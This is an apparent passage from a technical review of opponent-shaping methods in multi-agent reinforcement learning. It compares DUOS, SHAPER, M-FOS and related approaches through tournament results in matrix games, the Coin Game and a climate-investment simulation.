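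It is less clear whether the gain would last. In this version of the game, mutual cooperation gives each agent 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, while an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If j averages at least the 1 it can guarantee itself by defecting, i can't average more than about 4.33. DUOS exceeded that in the final match, and the naive learner averaged 0.90 over its lifetime. DUOS was therefore benefiting from the learner's mistakes, as i did in the earlier example, where it beat its Stackelberg value for 10,000 rounds but could not have done so indefinitely.

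DUOS cooperated with copies of itself in 93.4% of all rounds and 99.8% of those in the final match. Lee and colleagues helped it learn to do this by crediting each copy in training with the average of both copies' rewards. This objective is reasonable for a designer whose rule many agents will use, but a single self-interested agent would not have it.

Lee and colleagues also held tournaments in five games. They scaled each game's scores so that the best method got 1 and the worst 0:

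| Method | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Chicken | Stag hunt | Coin Game | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 1.000 | 0.841 | 0.829 | 0.727 | 0.680 | 0.815 |
| SHAPER | 0.631 | 1.000 | 0.032 | 0.902 | 1.000 | 0.713 |
| M-FOS | 0.583 | 0.646 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.844 | 0.614 |
| Naive learner | 0.150 | 0.000 | 0.868 | 0.637 | 0.302 | 0.391 |

DUOS has the highest mean, though its 95% interval (0.78 to 0.85) just touches SHAPER's (0.64 to 0.78). It came first in the prisoner's dilemma despite earning less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings, because the score is based only on its own reward.

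DUOS, trained only on the prisoner's dilemma, came fifth of seven in the stag hunt, earning 3.42 per round compared with 3.67 for M-FOS. It earned more than every opponent it played, because it sometimes hunted hare while the other hunted stag. A version trained on the stag hunt earned 0.25 more per round.

In the Coin Game, the learned rule was almost identical to a standard policy-gradient rule, so DUOS did no shaping there. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the restricted form of the rule they used for this game, which could only rescale the standard update.

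### Horizon, information and scale

| Method | What replaces the end of learning | What it sees of the other agent | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | The last of 100 updates | Its policy, or past play and rewards | Coin Game |
| SHAPER | The end of a trial | Its behaviour | Long grid-world versions of two matrix games |
| Good Shepherd | The last of 50 learning steps | Nothing once its policy is fixed | Four human participants |
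| Best Response Shaping | An approximate best response | A trained stand-in | Small games |
| MeVa | A discounted value | Its parameters | Repeated matrix games |
| In-context inference | The end of a 100-round episode | Its actions | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Language-model shaping | The last of five updates | Its actions | A small language model |
| DUOS | The last of 100 updates | Its actions | Coin Game, without shaping |

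Most of these methods need many practice opponents. DUOS observes very little of its opponent during play, but its training in the matrix games took about a million simulated lifetimes. FURTHER learns from a single run, which helps when agent i can't simulate its opponent, but it has to identify how the opponent learns while already interacting with it.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* applies Advantage Alignment to a problem with more agents than any in the table, a simulation of climate risk with five companies and three investors over 100 years. The companies and investors ended with more total wealth than those trained by a standard method. The experimenters first had to make spending on climate protection 70 times as effective to turn the simulation into a social dilemma. Advantage Alignment can handle a problem this large partly because it doesn't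 simulate the other agents' future updates.

### When two shapers meet

Agents trained only against naive learners all learn to play as if the other side will give way. In the chicken tournament, where two agents that swerve score 3 each, M-FOS scored 0.06 per round against SHAPER and SHAPER scored 0.26, because both usually drove straight and crashed. In the stag hunt, where neither agent has to give way, the same pair scored 3.97 each.

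DUOS, which had trained partly against copies, averaged 2.92 per round with a copy in chicken. Against M-FOS it did not swerve and earned 0.11. Lee and colleagues then trained a version on chicken itself, which gave way to M-FOS and earned 0.98 per round, while M-FOS earned 3.87. The new version was also much easier to exploit. An opponent trained specifically against it earned 0.89 more per round than tit-for-tat did, compared with 0.02 more against the original version.
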